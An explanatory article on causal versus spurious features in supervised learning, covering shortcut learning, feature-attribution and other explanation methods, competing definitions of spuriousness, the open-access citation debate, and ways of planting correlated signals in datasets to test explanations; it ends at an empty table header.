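# Causal and spurious features in supervised learning, and the use of planted signals to test explanation methods

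## Supervised learning, shortcuts and explanation methods

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to predict an answer from examples that include the answer. The trained program, or model, can give correct answers for a bad reason. For example, a model that reads X-rays may respond to a mark that one hospital leaves on its scans, and hardly at all to the disease. People who build or audit models look for such faults using explanation methods, which are techniques for finding out what a model's answer depends on. To test whether these methods are reliable, researchers deliberately add misleading features to a dataset, train a model on it, and compare the explanations with what they know about the data.

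An example is a single item of data, such as a photograph or a patient's record. Its features are its measurable properties, from the brightness of one pixel to the shape of a bird's beak. Its label is the answer the model should give. When the labels are categories such as "cat" and "dog", the task is classification and the model is a classifier. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and it usually returns a score or a probability for each label. The learning algorithm trains the model by repeatedly running the training examples through the function, computing a loss (a number that grows as the outputs move away from the labels), and changing the parameters slightly to lower the average loss. Two functions that give the same outputs on the training examples have the same loss on them, even if they use different features.

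A model can reach a low loss on the training examples just by memorising them. Practitioners therefore split their data at random before training and keep one part, the test set, away from the learning algorithm. Because the split is random, the two parts have the same distribution, so features and labels occur, and occur together, at about the same rates in both. A model that only memorised the training examples does badly on the test set, but one that learned a regularity found in both parts does well, even if nobody wanted it to use that regularity.

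### Shortcuts and shifted test sets

Consider an invented dataset of research papers. Each example is the record of one paper, including an image of its first page, and is labelled "well-cited" or "obscure". The label depends on whether the paper releases a reusable tool, such as a program that other researchers can run. This rule is made up and is not a claim about why real papers are cited. Some first pages also have a banner, a coloured strip across the top. The banner does not affect the label, so adding one to an obscure paper would leave it obscure. However, most of the well-cited papers in the dataset have a banner and most of the obscure ones do not. The banner is therefore a spurious feature, meaning one that correlates with the label but does not help determine it.

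A learning algorithm can lower the loss by using the tool, which may show only in a sentence of the abstract, the banner, which shows in a few rows of pixels, or some mixture of the two. The ordinary test set doesn't reveal which it uses. A random split puts banners in both parts in the same pattern, so a classifier that relies on the banner scores about as well on the test papers as on the training papers. Detecting this reliance requires papers from a different distribution, for instance a test set in which banners are equally common under both labels. A classifier that relies only on the banner does no better than chance on that set, while one that relies on the tool scores as before. Such a difference between the training data and the data a model is later used on is called a distribution shift.

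In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on test data drawn from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data that differ systematically. In their toy example, a simple three-layer network learned to classify images of stars and moons. The stars in the training images were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new images with the same pattern, but did no better than chance when the pattern was removed. At least three rules fit the training images, based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), and no test on similar images can distinguish them. A test on shifted data can also miss a shortcut. If the sizes of the objects were randomised but their locations kept the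 same pattern, a network that counted white pixels would fail, but one that relied on location would still pass.

Models learn shortcuts partly because their training data does not specify which features define a label. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses a running example of bird photographs labelled "landbird" or "waterbird". Waterbirds mostly appear in front of water, and models trained on such photographs often classify them by the background. The training objective does not penalize this, since the algorithm receives only images and labels. An older name for the phenomenon is Clever Hans behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand language but was responding to its questioners' faces. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) describes the best-known machine case, an image classifier that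 relied on a source tag in horse photographs.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of real-world distribution shift, subpopulation shift and domain shift. CelebA, a collection of face photographs, illustrates subpopulation shift. It contains very few blond men, so models trained to recognise blond hair typically learn to use gender and fail on blond men. In domain shift, the data come from a new source. For example, the medical collection Camelyon17 has training images from three hospitals and test images from a fourth, where traces of how the first three stained their slides may no longer help predict the label.

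Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) show in *Feature salience* that an ordinary test can fail to reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut. They took 4,800 photographs of cats and as many of dogs, and laid a translucent watermark over 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. They measured performance by AUROC, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen dog as more dog-like than a randomly chosen cat (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Models trained on these photographs scored 0.92 on test images with the same 80/20 pattern, 0.79 on images where half of each class had the watermark, and 0.86 on images with no watermark. Models trained with the watermark on half of each class scored about 0.89 on all three test sets. An engineer who tested each model only on images with the same watermark pattern as its training data would therefore have preferred the models with the shortcut.

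A shifted test works only if the tester already suspects the right feature or happens to collect data in which it changes. Even then, a drop in the score does not identify the cause, because a fourth hospital may differ from the other three in its patients as well as its stains. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out that practitioners often want to know which part of the image is responsible.

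Searching a dataset for suspicious correlations can identify features a model might use, but it can't show whether a trained model uses them. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) examined MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the label "contradiction" means that the second sentence contradicts the first. The odds of that label are nearly three times as high with the word "never" as without it (odds ratio 2.86). To test whether trained models used such features, the researchers edited them out of the sentences, kept the meaning relation intact, and checked whether the models' predictions changed. Of ten suspect features, they confirmed nine for the language model BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model. Both models were trained on the same pairs, so correlations in the dataset could not have predicted this difference.

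### Kinds of explanation

Explanation methods are meant to identify the features a model uses without needing a list of candidates in advance. The most common kind is feature attribution, which scores each feature of a single input by its importance to the output. For an image, the scores form a heat map, or saliency map, over the image.

The simplest score is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one feature changes. It can miss features that matter. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x, the only input, raised the output to 1.

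Their own method, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image, and accumulates the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input. For feature i of an input x with baseline x′, the score is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The scores add up to the difference between the two outputs. In the example, with the baseline at 0, x now gets the full credit of 1.

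Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a team's gain among its players. Here the features are the players, and a feature's value is its average contribution to the output over every order in which the features can be added. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the widely used SHAP framework on this idea in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) shows that, for a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the feature's difference from its average.

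*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation for images. The method works backwards through the network, dividing the output score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the input, and keeps the total constant. It can also be applied to words, as in *What is relevant in a text document?*, and a word can count for or against a given class.

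These methods can disagree even on trivial functions. For example, a model might return the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it alone limits the output, while Shapley values give each number half. Sundararajan and colleagues, who use this example, concede that preferring one answer over the other "seems somewhat subjective". The methods also disagree widely on realistic tasks. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean the same ordering of the features.

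A pixel or a single word often means little to a person. Concept-based explanations use named ideas, such as stripes or, for the papers, "has a banner". For instance, the method in *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) explains a classification by selecting a rule made up of such concepts.

Other methods rank the training examples by how much each contributed to a given output. If a classifier labels a paper well-cited because of its banner, other papers with banners should appear near the top of the list.

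Researchers can also ask a language model for its reasons. The reply is also generated text, and Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Pando* that models can give fluent reasons that do not reflect the computation behind the answer. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing people find it, from its faithfulness, or how well it matches what the model does.

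The last group of tools analyses a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes on the way to an output. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations directly into scores for possible next words. A sparse autoencoder converts activations into a larger set of features, few of them active at once, in the hope that each will have a recognisable meaning. The one in *DECODE* (2026) turns 3,584 dimensions of the language model Gemma-2-9b into 16,384 features, each with 20 examples that activate it. Circuit tracing tracks how such features influence one another from layer to layer.

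### The trouble with natural data

Suppose a saliency map for the papers classifier highlights the banner. The classifier may depend on the banner, in which case the map is right, or it may depend on the tool, and the map highlights the banner because the banner is bright. The map looks the same either way. Sundararajan and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to evaluate attribution methods by experiment. They couldn't think of a test that separated a misbehaving method from a misbehaving model, or from side effects of altering the data, so they turned to mathematical axioms that a good method should satisfy.

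Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) argue in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that feature attribution methods can't be evaluated directly on natural datasets, because the spurious correlations that people want the methods to find are by definition unknown. Serena Booth made the same point in MIT News' *How well do explanation methods for machine-learning models work?*, saying "We don't understand our datasets that well".

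Human judgement is a poor test of whether an explanation map is correct, because people may expect the model to use different features from the ones it actually uses. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) imagine a set of X-rays in which every image with a tumour also has a small cross at the bottom. A model trained on them will rely on the cross, so a correct map will highlight it, but a doctor who expects to see the tumour highlighted will call the map bad.

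Automatic scores also have problems. Many hide part of the image and check whether the output changes, assuming that it should if the hidden part matters. One such score, Average Drop, keeps only the regions that the map highlights and rates the map higher if the model's confidence stays high. Domeniconi and colleagues note that a map highlighting every pixel gets the best possible score. Zhou and colleagues object to scores that remove the top-rated features one at a time. If a model outputs yes when either of two features is present, and both are, removing the first doesn't change the output, so the score counts that feature as unimportant.

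Features are also hard to remove cleanly. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, observe that removing a feature from natural data usually means replacing it with an estimate, which can leave artifacts or produce an input unlike anything in the training set. A change in the model's output may then be caused by the replacement rather than the feature's absence.

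Planting features removes much of this ignorance. A researcher who writes the label rule for the papers and prints the banners herself knows what determines the label and how often the banner appears with it. She can also produce the same page with and without a banner, so she doesn't have to fill in a patch where one was removed. She still doesn't know what the trained classifier learned, but she can add a banner to a page, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the output changes.

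## What makes a feature causal or spurious

The difference between the tool and the banner lies in how the papers get their labels. The label-generating process is the rule or mechanism, natural or designed, that fixes the label of each example. For the invented papers it fits on one line. Let T be 1 if a paper releases a reusable tool and 0 if it does not, let B be 1 if its first page has a banner, and let Y be 1 for "well-cited" and 0 for "obscure". Then

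Y := T

This is a structural equation. The sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side, so adding a tool to an obscure paper changes its label, but relabelling the paper doesn't give it a tool. Most real processes have several inputs and some randomness, so the general form is Y := f(X₁, …, Xₖ, N), where the Xs are features and the noise N is everything else that affects the label Y.

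### Observing a feature and setting it

A feature is causal if changing it, with all else fixed, changes the label or its probability. Changing a spurious feature, such as the banner, would leave the label as it is. Both definitions depend on the difference between observing a feature's value and setting that value from outside, which is an intervention. P(Y | X = x) is the probability of a label among the examples that happen to have X = x. P(Y | do(X = x)) is its probability after someone replaces whatever normally determines X with the constant x and leaves the other equations alone.

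Suppose half of the invented papers are well-cited, and that 80% of the well-cited papers and 20% of the obscure ones have a banner. Then P(Y = 1 | B = 1) = 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8, so a banner predicts that a paper is well-cited. But B does not appear in the equation for Y, so printing a banner on every paper would change no labels, and P(Y = 1 | do(B = 1)) is 0.5, the same as if no paper had one. For the tool, the probability is 1 whether we observe it or set it.

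*On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) illustrates the difference with the correlation between storks and human births. The number of storks may help predict the birth rate, but a government could not raise it by bringing in more storks.

A feature's effect on the label has to be tested one example at a time, with all else fixed, because effects can cancel out in an average. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, uses a toy model of reviews in which every sentence is made up of a subject such as "the pizza", a linking verb that may be negated ("was" or "was not"), and a description such as "delicious" or "greasy". The sentiment label depends on the verb and the description. If half of the descriptions are favourable whichever verb comes before them, changing "was" to "was not" in every sentence flips every label but leaves the share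 of positive labels at one half, so P(Y | do(X₂ = "was not")) equals P(Y | do(X₂ = "was")). A label is counterfactually invariant to a feature if changing that feature alone would not alter the label in any example.

### Do free papers get more citations?

For real papers, nobody knows the equation that determines citations. One long dispute is whether open access, which means that anyone can read a paper without a subscription, increases them. *Citation Advantage of Open Access Articles* (Eysenbach, 2006) followed 1,492 articles from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, of which 212 were free to read because their authors had paid. According to *How open science helps researchers succeed*, the free articles were twice as likely as the others to have a citation after 4 to 10 months, and nearly three times as likely after 10 to 16 months. The same review mentions a comparison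 of over 1.3 million articles in ten disciplines, where the free ones had 36% to 172% more citations. The title of the editorial accompanying Eysenbach's article, *Open Access Increases Citation Rate* (MacCallum and Parthasarathy, 2006), presents his result as causal.

Eysenbach adjusted for the number of authors, their publication records, their discipline and several other properties. But no database records how good authors thought their paper was. If authors tend to pay to make their best work free to read, free papers will collect more citations even if free access has no effect.

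Philip Davis, a communications researcher at Cornell University, ran an experiment to test whether free access increases citations. In *Open access publishing, article downloads, and citations*, Davis, Lewenstein and colleagues (2008) randomly chose 247 of 1,619 articles from 11 physiology journals to be free on publication. The others required a subscription for the first year. In the first six months, the free articles had 89% more full-text downloads. But nine to twelve months after publication, 59% of them had at least one citation, compared with 63% of the others. After adjusting for other properties of the articles, they estimated that free access multiplied the expected number of citations by 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.10).

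Stevan Harnad, an information scientist at the University of Southampton, objected at once in *Davis et al's 1-year Study of Self-Selection Bias* (2008). He argued that one year was too short, since most earlier studies had found no advantage that early either. He added that early downloads had predicted later citations in his own work. He also wanted a comparison group of articles that authors had chosen to make free. Unless such articles showed an advantage in the same journals and year, he argued, the trial could not establish that randomisation had removed it.

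The next trial addressed the complaint about time. *Open access, readership, citations* (Davis, 2011) reported on 36 journals across the sciences, social sciences and humanities after three years. According to Physics World's *Study queries open access benefits*, Davis had made 712 of the 3,245 papers free at random. These again had more downloads, but they were not cited more or sooner than the others. Harnad, in *On Methodology and Advocacy*, replied that the comparison group was still missing, that the sample was small, and that most of the subscription articles had become free after a year.

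The missing group matters less than Harnad suggested. Random assignment is enough to estimate the effect of free access in these journals, because random selection doesn't depend on a paper's quality. The group is needed to support the separate claim that authors' choices explain the advantage seen in other studies. Davis and colleagues found only 20 articles in the first trial that authors had put online themselves, and the estimate for those (a ratio of 0.90, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.55) is too imprecise to settle the question. The point about subscriptions is stronger, because it changes what the intervention was. Where the articles opened after a year, the trial compared papers that were free immediately with papers that became free later, so it provides little evidence about papers that never become free.

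Gargouri, Hajjem, Harnad and colleagues (2010) tested self-selection another way in *Self-Selected or Mandated, Open Access Increases Citation Impact for Higher Quality Research*. They studied four institutions that require their researchers to put papers in a free archive. If free papers are cited more because researchers choose to archive their best work, the citation advantage should shrink where archiving is required. In a sample of 27,197 articles, it was about as large as where archiving was voluntary. But only around 60% of the papers at these institutions were in the archives, so researchers could still have been leaving out their weaker ones. Gargouri and colleagues concede this possibility but consider it increasingly implausible.

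Later evidence points to a smaller effect than the early studies did. Ottaviani (2016), in *The Post-Embargo Open Access Citation Advantage*, looked at articles that became free when an embargo ended, regardless of their authors' wishes, and found an advantage of up to 19%. *The state of OA* cites another analysis that put it at 8% after modelling authors' selection. The first Davis trial is compatible with an effect of 8%, because its confidence interval extends to a 10% increase and its designers had planned only to detect differences of about 20%. Langham-Putrow, Bakker and Riegelman (2021), in *Is the open access citation advantage real?*, reviewed 134 studies, of which 64 found an advantage, 37 found none and 32 found one only in parts of their data. Only two of the studies were randomised. The reviewers judged three to have a low overall risk of bias, and the results of those three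 conflicted.

The trials make it unlikely that free access doubles citations, at least in the journals and period they covered, but they don't rule out a modest effect. A model that predicted citations from free access would probably be using a feature that is mostly spurious and perhaps slightly causal.

### Rival definitions

Few machine learning researchers can run a trial to find out what affects their labels. They usually have a fixed dataset, and many define "spurious" in ways they can test with that data. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 papers on spurious correlations and found a causal definition in only 12.

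Eisenstein traces the causal definition to the economist Herbert Simon, writing in 1954. Under this definition, a correlation is spurious if it has no direct causal explanation, for instance because a third variable affects both variables. One can test for this by holding the third variable constant and checking whether the correlation disappears. *The Trap of Trajectory* (2026), a paper on the memory of AI agents, uses this test and counts a correlation as spurious if it is statistically significant overall but no longer distinguishable from zero once the suspected common cause is held constant.

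Such a test works only if the tester already knows that the third variable is a common cause of the other two and not a step between them. Suppose grants increase citations only by leading researchers to build tools, which bring citations. Among papers with a tool, those with a grant would have no more citations than those without, so the correlation would disappear even though grants do cause citations. A correlation can also become indistinguishable from zero because the sample is small.

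*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) counts every word that alone gives information about the label as spurious, so its definition requires no causal knowledge. Under this view, no single feature should be informative about the label in a test of language understanding. With two labels, that means p(y | xᵢ) = 0.5 for every word xᵢ. Film reviews containing "amazing" are more often positive, but the word can also follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

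Gardner and colleagues also show how easily people produce such correlations. Suppose someone collecting examples starts from balanced data but discards a negative example containing "amazing" with probability r and draws another. The share of positive examples among those with the word is then 1/(2 − r), or two thirds at r = 0.5. Collecting more data in the same way makes the imbalance easier to detect but doesn't reduce it. In SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from the other, contradict it or do neither, they found a very large number of words with significant correlations, including even "for" and "to".

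Eisenstein's main objection is that this definition treats very different words alike. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with positive sentiment, "pizza" because reviewers happen to like it. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" does not change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. It is also much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as an insult.

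His toy model, which has two dishes, pizza and sushi, shows that a feature can correlate with the label without affecting it, or affect it without correlating with it. Pizza appears with a favourable opinion in a fraction (1 + α)/4 of sentences and with an unfavourable one in (1 − α)/4. If the rest of the sentence always expresses the opinion correctly, P(positive | pizza) is (1 + α)/2. At α = 0.6 that is 0.8, as high as for the banner, yet changing the dish never changes the label. If exactly half of the favourable sentences and half of the unfavourable ones contain a negated verb, "delicious" occurs as often in bad reviews ("was not delicious") as in good ones. Neither the verb nor the description then predicts the label on its own, although changing either one flips it.

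So a uniform p(y | xᵢ) does not show that a word has no effect. Uniformity also requires an exact balance that becomes rarer as the grammar grows, so nearly every word in real text counts as spurious. Gardner and colleagues accept this for tests of understanding, but they concede that "amazing" is a useful cue for merely classifying reviews. The definition fails outside language. It would make the tool a spurious feature of the invented papers, although the tool alone determines the label.

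Other researchers use the invariance definition, under which a relation between a feature and the label is spurious if it changes between environments. An environment is a source of data, such as one hospital or one journal. Bell and Wang found a closely related idea, that correlations should generalise to unseen data, in 126 of the 287 papers they examined, more than any other idea.

This definition lets an algorithm look for spurious features in data from several sources. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested one such algorithm, invariant risk minimisation, which adds a penalty to the loss when the same classifier is not the best one for every training environment. In one set-up, they inserted words into texts so that the inserted word matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and never in the final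 test. They tried three ways of producing the correlation on each of three datasets. In all nine cases, the method beat ordinary training on the final test, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. However, it did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse than ordinary training on data like the training data, where the correlation still held.

The method succeeded because the strength of the planted correlation differed between the two training environments. If 80% of well-cited papers had a banner in every journal, the penalty would not push the model to ignore the banner. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) uses synthetic data with a similar difficulty, in which the statistics of the spurious features across environments partly resemble those of the invariant features. Bell and Wang give a natural example, in which the tidal range and the brightness of the night both follow the phases of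 the moon. Altering the tide would not brighten the night, so the correlation is spurious in the causal sense, but it is stable and useful for prediction.

Another problem is that someone has to decide which changes in environment count. Bell and Wang argue that demanding stability everywhere would make all correlations spurious, since for any correlation one can imagine data in which it fails. Eisenstein suggests that the causal and invariance definitions still often agree because complex systems usually consist of parts that change separately. For example, how often people praise pizza changes more easily than the meaning of "delicious". On this account, instability is evidence that a feature is not causal, but it doesn't make the feature non-causal.

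Negation is difficult for all of these definitions. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, compare the word "not" with the film title "Titanic". Both can correlate with the sentiment of a review, and researchers have called both kinds of word spurious. To separate them, Joshi and colleagues use two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity (PN) is the chance that an example with the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature changed.
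- The probability of sufficiency (PS) is the chance that an example with neither would gain the label if someone added the feature.

In symbols, with Y(Xᵢ = x) for the label an example would have if Xᵢ were set to x,

PN = P(Y(Xᵢ ≠ x) ≠ y | Xᵢ = x, Y = y)

PS = P(Y(Xᵢ = x) = y | Xᵢ ≠ x, Y ≠ y)

The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are averages over the contexts in which a feature can occur. The film title "Titanic" scores zero on both, since swapping one title for another doesn't change the opinion. "Not" has a high PN, because removing it often changes the meaning, but a low PS, because adding it to an arbitrary sentence doesn't necessarily produce the label.

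Joshi and colleagues define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS. They admit that this may be too strict, since context can alter the effect of almost any word. The definition also counts some clear causes as spurious. If the invented rule required both a tool and a manual, adding a tool to an obscure paper without a manual would not make it well-cited. The tool's PS would therefore fall below 1, even though no paper could be well-cited without a tool. The two separate probabilities are more informative than the single score, because they imply that a good model should ignore "Titanic" but use "not" in combination with the words around it.

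### When the label produces the features

In the examples so far, the features cause the label, but often the label causes the features. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. They call predicting a cause from its effects anticausal. Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf (2018) argue in *Generalization in anti-causal learning* that most machine learning tasks are anticausal.

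One task in Grunenwald and colleagues' experiments is to classify films as thrillers or romances from descriptions of their plots. A film's genre shapes its description, so deleting "murder" from the description does not turn a thriller into a romance. If a feature is causal only when changing it changes the label, then no word in the description is causal, whether it is "murder" or a meaningless word that a researcher has planted.

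An obvious fix is to reverse the intervention by setting the label and seeing which features change. If the film had been a romance, "murder" would probably be missing from the description. *Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark for spurious correlations in images, describes a correlated, non-causal feature as one that often occurs with a class but does not cause it, "nor vice versa".

That repair works for accidental correlations but can fail for planted ones. Many designers look at the label before deciding whether to insert the feature, as Grunenwald and colleagues did in one of their three mechanisms. The planted feature is then an effect of the label, just as "murder" is. Because the direction of causation doesn't distinguish them, a researcher needs another reason to say that one belongs to the task and the other doesn't. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining the Efficacy of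 Counterfactually Augmented Data*, expect the link between words and the concepts they express to be more stable than links among background variables such as genre and production quality. This criterion is reasonable, but it relies on invariance and knowledge of language as well as causation.

The probability of a label given a feature can be unstable even when the label causes the feature, because it also depends on the class proportions. Suppose "murder" appears in 60% of thriller descriptions and 20% of romance descriptions. If the two genres are equally common, a description with the word is a thriller with probability 0.75. If 90% of the films are thrillers, the probability rises to 0.96, even though the word is as common within each genre as before. Grunenwald and colleagues therefore claim success on the film task only for environments with the same class proportions.

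Even a well-trained model may use irrelevant features in such tasks because they can help it predict the label. Kaushik and colleagues compared two simple linear models with a common background factor. In the first, one feature causes the label and the other is merely correlated with it. Ordinary regression gives the second feature a weight of zero if the first is measured exactly. If the first is measured with error, the irrelevant feature gets some weight. For example, when every coefficient and variance in the model is 1, including the variance of the error, the causal feature gets a weight of 0.6 and the irrelevant one 0.2. In the anticausal version, where the label produces one of the features, the irrelevant feature gets some weight even without measurement error, because it carries information about the background factor, and so about the label, that the other feature doesn't fully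 supply.

The same text can be a cause or an effect of its label, depending on whose judgement the label records. Eisenstein notes that a reviewer may have an opinion in mind and write accordingly, in which case the label comes first. Or an annotator may read the finished review and choose a label, in which case the text comes first. *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) uses product reviews to illustrate both cases. Readers' votes on whether a review is helpful result from its text, whereas the paper treats a film reviewer's star rating as a cause of what the reviewer writes. For the invented papers, the direction is clear because the rule derives the label from the tool.

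### Causes of the label and causes of the output

A trained classifier adds another equation, Ŷ := g(X), where Ŷ is the predicted label, X is the whole input and g is the function that training produced. A feature may matter in one equation and not in the other. If the classifier uses only banners, for example, the banner affects the predicted label but not the true one, while the tool does the reverse. An explanation of the classifier describes g, so it can correctly give a high score to a spurious feature.

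Definitions sometimes mix what determines the label with what influences the classifier. *Spawrious* calls a correlated feature spurious only if the classifier has come to treat it as part of the class, so the same background can be spurious for one classifier and not for another. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) defines a causal word as one we would expect, all else being equal, to be a determining factor in assigning the label. By that standard, "boring" is causal in a book review and "free" is not. But the paper's classifier had learned to associate "free" with negative reviews because the word occurs in many of them, so "free" was a cause of the classifier's output without being a cause of the label.

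Veitch and colleagues call a predictor f counterfactually invariant to a property Z if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′, where X(z) is the input as it would have been with Z set to z. Changing "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food" and comparing the predictions tests this condition. They point out that the condition concerns the predicted label, while the reason for wanting it is a belief that the cuisine doesn't affect the true sentiment label.

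Questions about the output are much easier to answer by experiment. Davis had to wait three years to see what free access did to citations, but anyone with a copy of a classifier can change an input and run it again. Changing only the feature in question is often slow, so Ravuru and Srivastava first screen their suspect features on existing data. They look at examples that contain the cue but don't have the label it suggests, such as sentence pairs that contain "never" and are not contradictions. If the model still predicts "contradiction" more often there than it does without the cue, they go on to test the feature by editing inputs. The screen alone can't prove that the model relies on "never", because something else that tends to accompany the word might be responsible.

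Gardner and colleagues ran a more artificial test, giving models one-word inputs. In models trained on SNLI, the predicted probability of a label was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for words strongly correlated with that label in the dataset than for weakly correlated words. A one-word input hardly has a correct label, so the result shows what affects the output but not how often it leads to mistakes on normal sentences.

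Joshi and colleagues stress that a model should change its answer when someone removes a "not" that matters, so a change in the output is not always a fault. For such features, a tester must check whether the model relies on the feature alone, using examples that share it but have different labels. These examples also differ in other ways. Joshi and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on pairs of sentences that share most of their words, but where the second does not follow from the first. It was right on 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI, the collection it was trained on, but on only 56.2% of those from HANS, a set designed to expose reliance on shared words. HANS also contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as "The senators were helped by the managers", so part of the gap may come from unfamiliar grammar rather than reliance on overlap.

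### Does it depend on what the model is for?

Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness is "in the eye of the beholder". Besides generalisation, the papers they surveyed judged spuriousness by relevance to the task (104 papers), social or ethical harm (80), and whether a human would use the feature (53), and some used more than one criterion. Bell and Wang discuss a pneumonia-detection model that responded to a metal token technicians place on the patient before taking an X-ray. One researcher might object that the token has nothing to do with lungs, another that the model will fail at a new hospital, a third that no doctor would diagnose this way, and a fourth that patients could be harmed.

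These objections don't always apply together. A model might outperform doctors by using a real sign of disease that no human notices, which would be a fault only if models were expected to use the same features as humans. Which features are relevant can also depend on how people chose the labels. One photograph in ImageNet, a large image collection, shows an angler holding up a fish. Its only label is "tench", so the angler counts as background, even though the photographer probably saw the angler as part of the subject.

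The objection is right that whether a model should use a feature depends on the model's purpose. A forecaster can reasonably use the tide to predict how bright the night will be, but someone trying to make the night brighter cannot use it, because changing the tide does not change the light. That fact is the same for both people, so a model's purpose affects how much a spurious correlation matters but does not make the correlation causal.

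Purposes matter earlier, when somebody chooses the label and specifies the intervention. Veitch and colleagues describe an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer and more detailed review, which readers then find more helpful. If enthusiasm has no other effect, changing it changes the number of helpful votes when length and detail can change with it, but not when they are held fixed. Both answers are correct, and Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to judge which dependencies are spurious for the use in question. Eisenstein similarly argues that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without domain knowledge.

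## How to correlate a feature with a label it does not affect

The rule that sets the labels in the invented dataset does not use banners, so any paper can carry one, whether it is well-cited or obscure. A designer can fix every label first and then decide which first pages to print a banner on. If she consults the labels while deciding, banners and labels will correlate, but adding or removing a banner afterwards does not change any label. Phua (2026), in *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction*, uses a program that generates training data in this order. It draws a random logical rule and a random table of true-or-false values, applies the rule to the table to compute the labels, and can then append spurious columns.

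### Three mechanisms

Such a correlation can also come from a hidden common cause or from choosing which examples to keep. Grunenwald and colleagues built all three mechanisms into text, using causal terms from Veitch and colleagues. In their graphs, arrows run from cause to effect, Y is the label, and Z is a signal that appears in part of the text.

When the label generates the feature, the graph is Y → Z → text. In the papers example, a banner would be printed on the pages of most well-cited papers and few obscure ones. Grunenwald and colleagues inserted "moon" or "sun", depending on the label, before every common function word in book reviews, such as "the" or "of". They first corrupted 20% of the training labels, because otherwise the genuine content of the reviews might have predicted the label so reliably that a model could ignore the inserted words.

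With a hidden common cause U, the graph is Y ← U → Z → text. Suppose some papers had a publicity campaign, which can make a paper well-cited even without a tool and also pays for a banner. Banners would then be more common on well-cited papers without attracting any citations themselves. Veitch and colleagues imagine a shop where books get more positive reviews than other products and book buyers are also more likely to mark reviews as helpful. Positive reviews would then have more helpful votes partly because so many of them are about books.

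Grunenwald and colleagues set U equal to the original label in half of the texts and drew it at random in the rest. Where U differed from the original label, they changed the recorded label to U with a fixed probability, 0.8 for the book reviews. Under this procedure, the recorded label matches U in 95% of the reviews but the original label in only 80%. The inserted word indicates U with a few errors, so it predicts the recorded label better than the original label does.

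Selection can create a correlation without changing any example. Its graph is Y → S ← Z, where S indicates whether an example enters the dataset. Suppose half of all papers have a banner, regardless of their label. If a collector keeps every well-cited paper with a banner and every obscure paper without one, but discards three quarters of the others, 80% of the remaining papers with a banner will be well-cited. Veitch and colleagues give the example of a dataset limited to films with at least 100 reviews. If most romantic comedies get that many reviews but only excellent horror films do, genre and score will correlate in the dataset.

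In their selection experiments, Grunenwald and colleagues mostly kept helpful reviews with four or five stars and unhelpful reviews with one or two. They selected news articles and film plots by length, so that most romances had long descriptions and most thrillers had short ones. The table gives the settings for all three mechanisms.

| Mechanism | What the parameter measures | Two training environments | Reversed test |
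|---|---|---|---|
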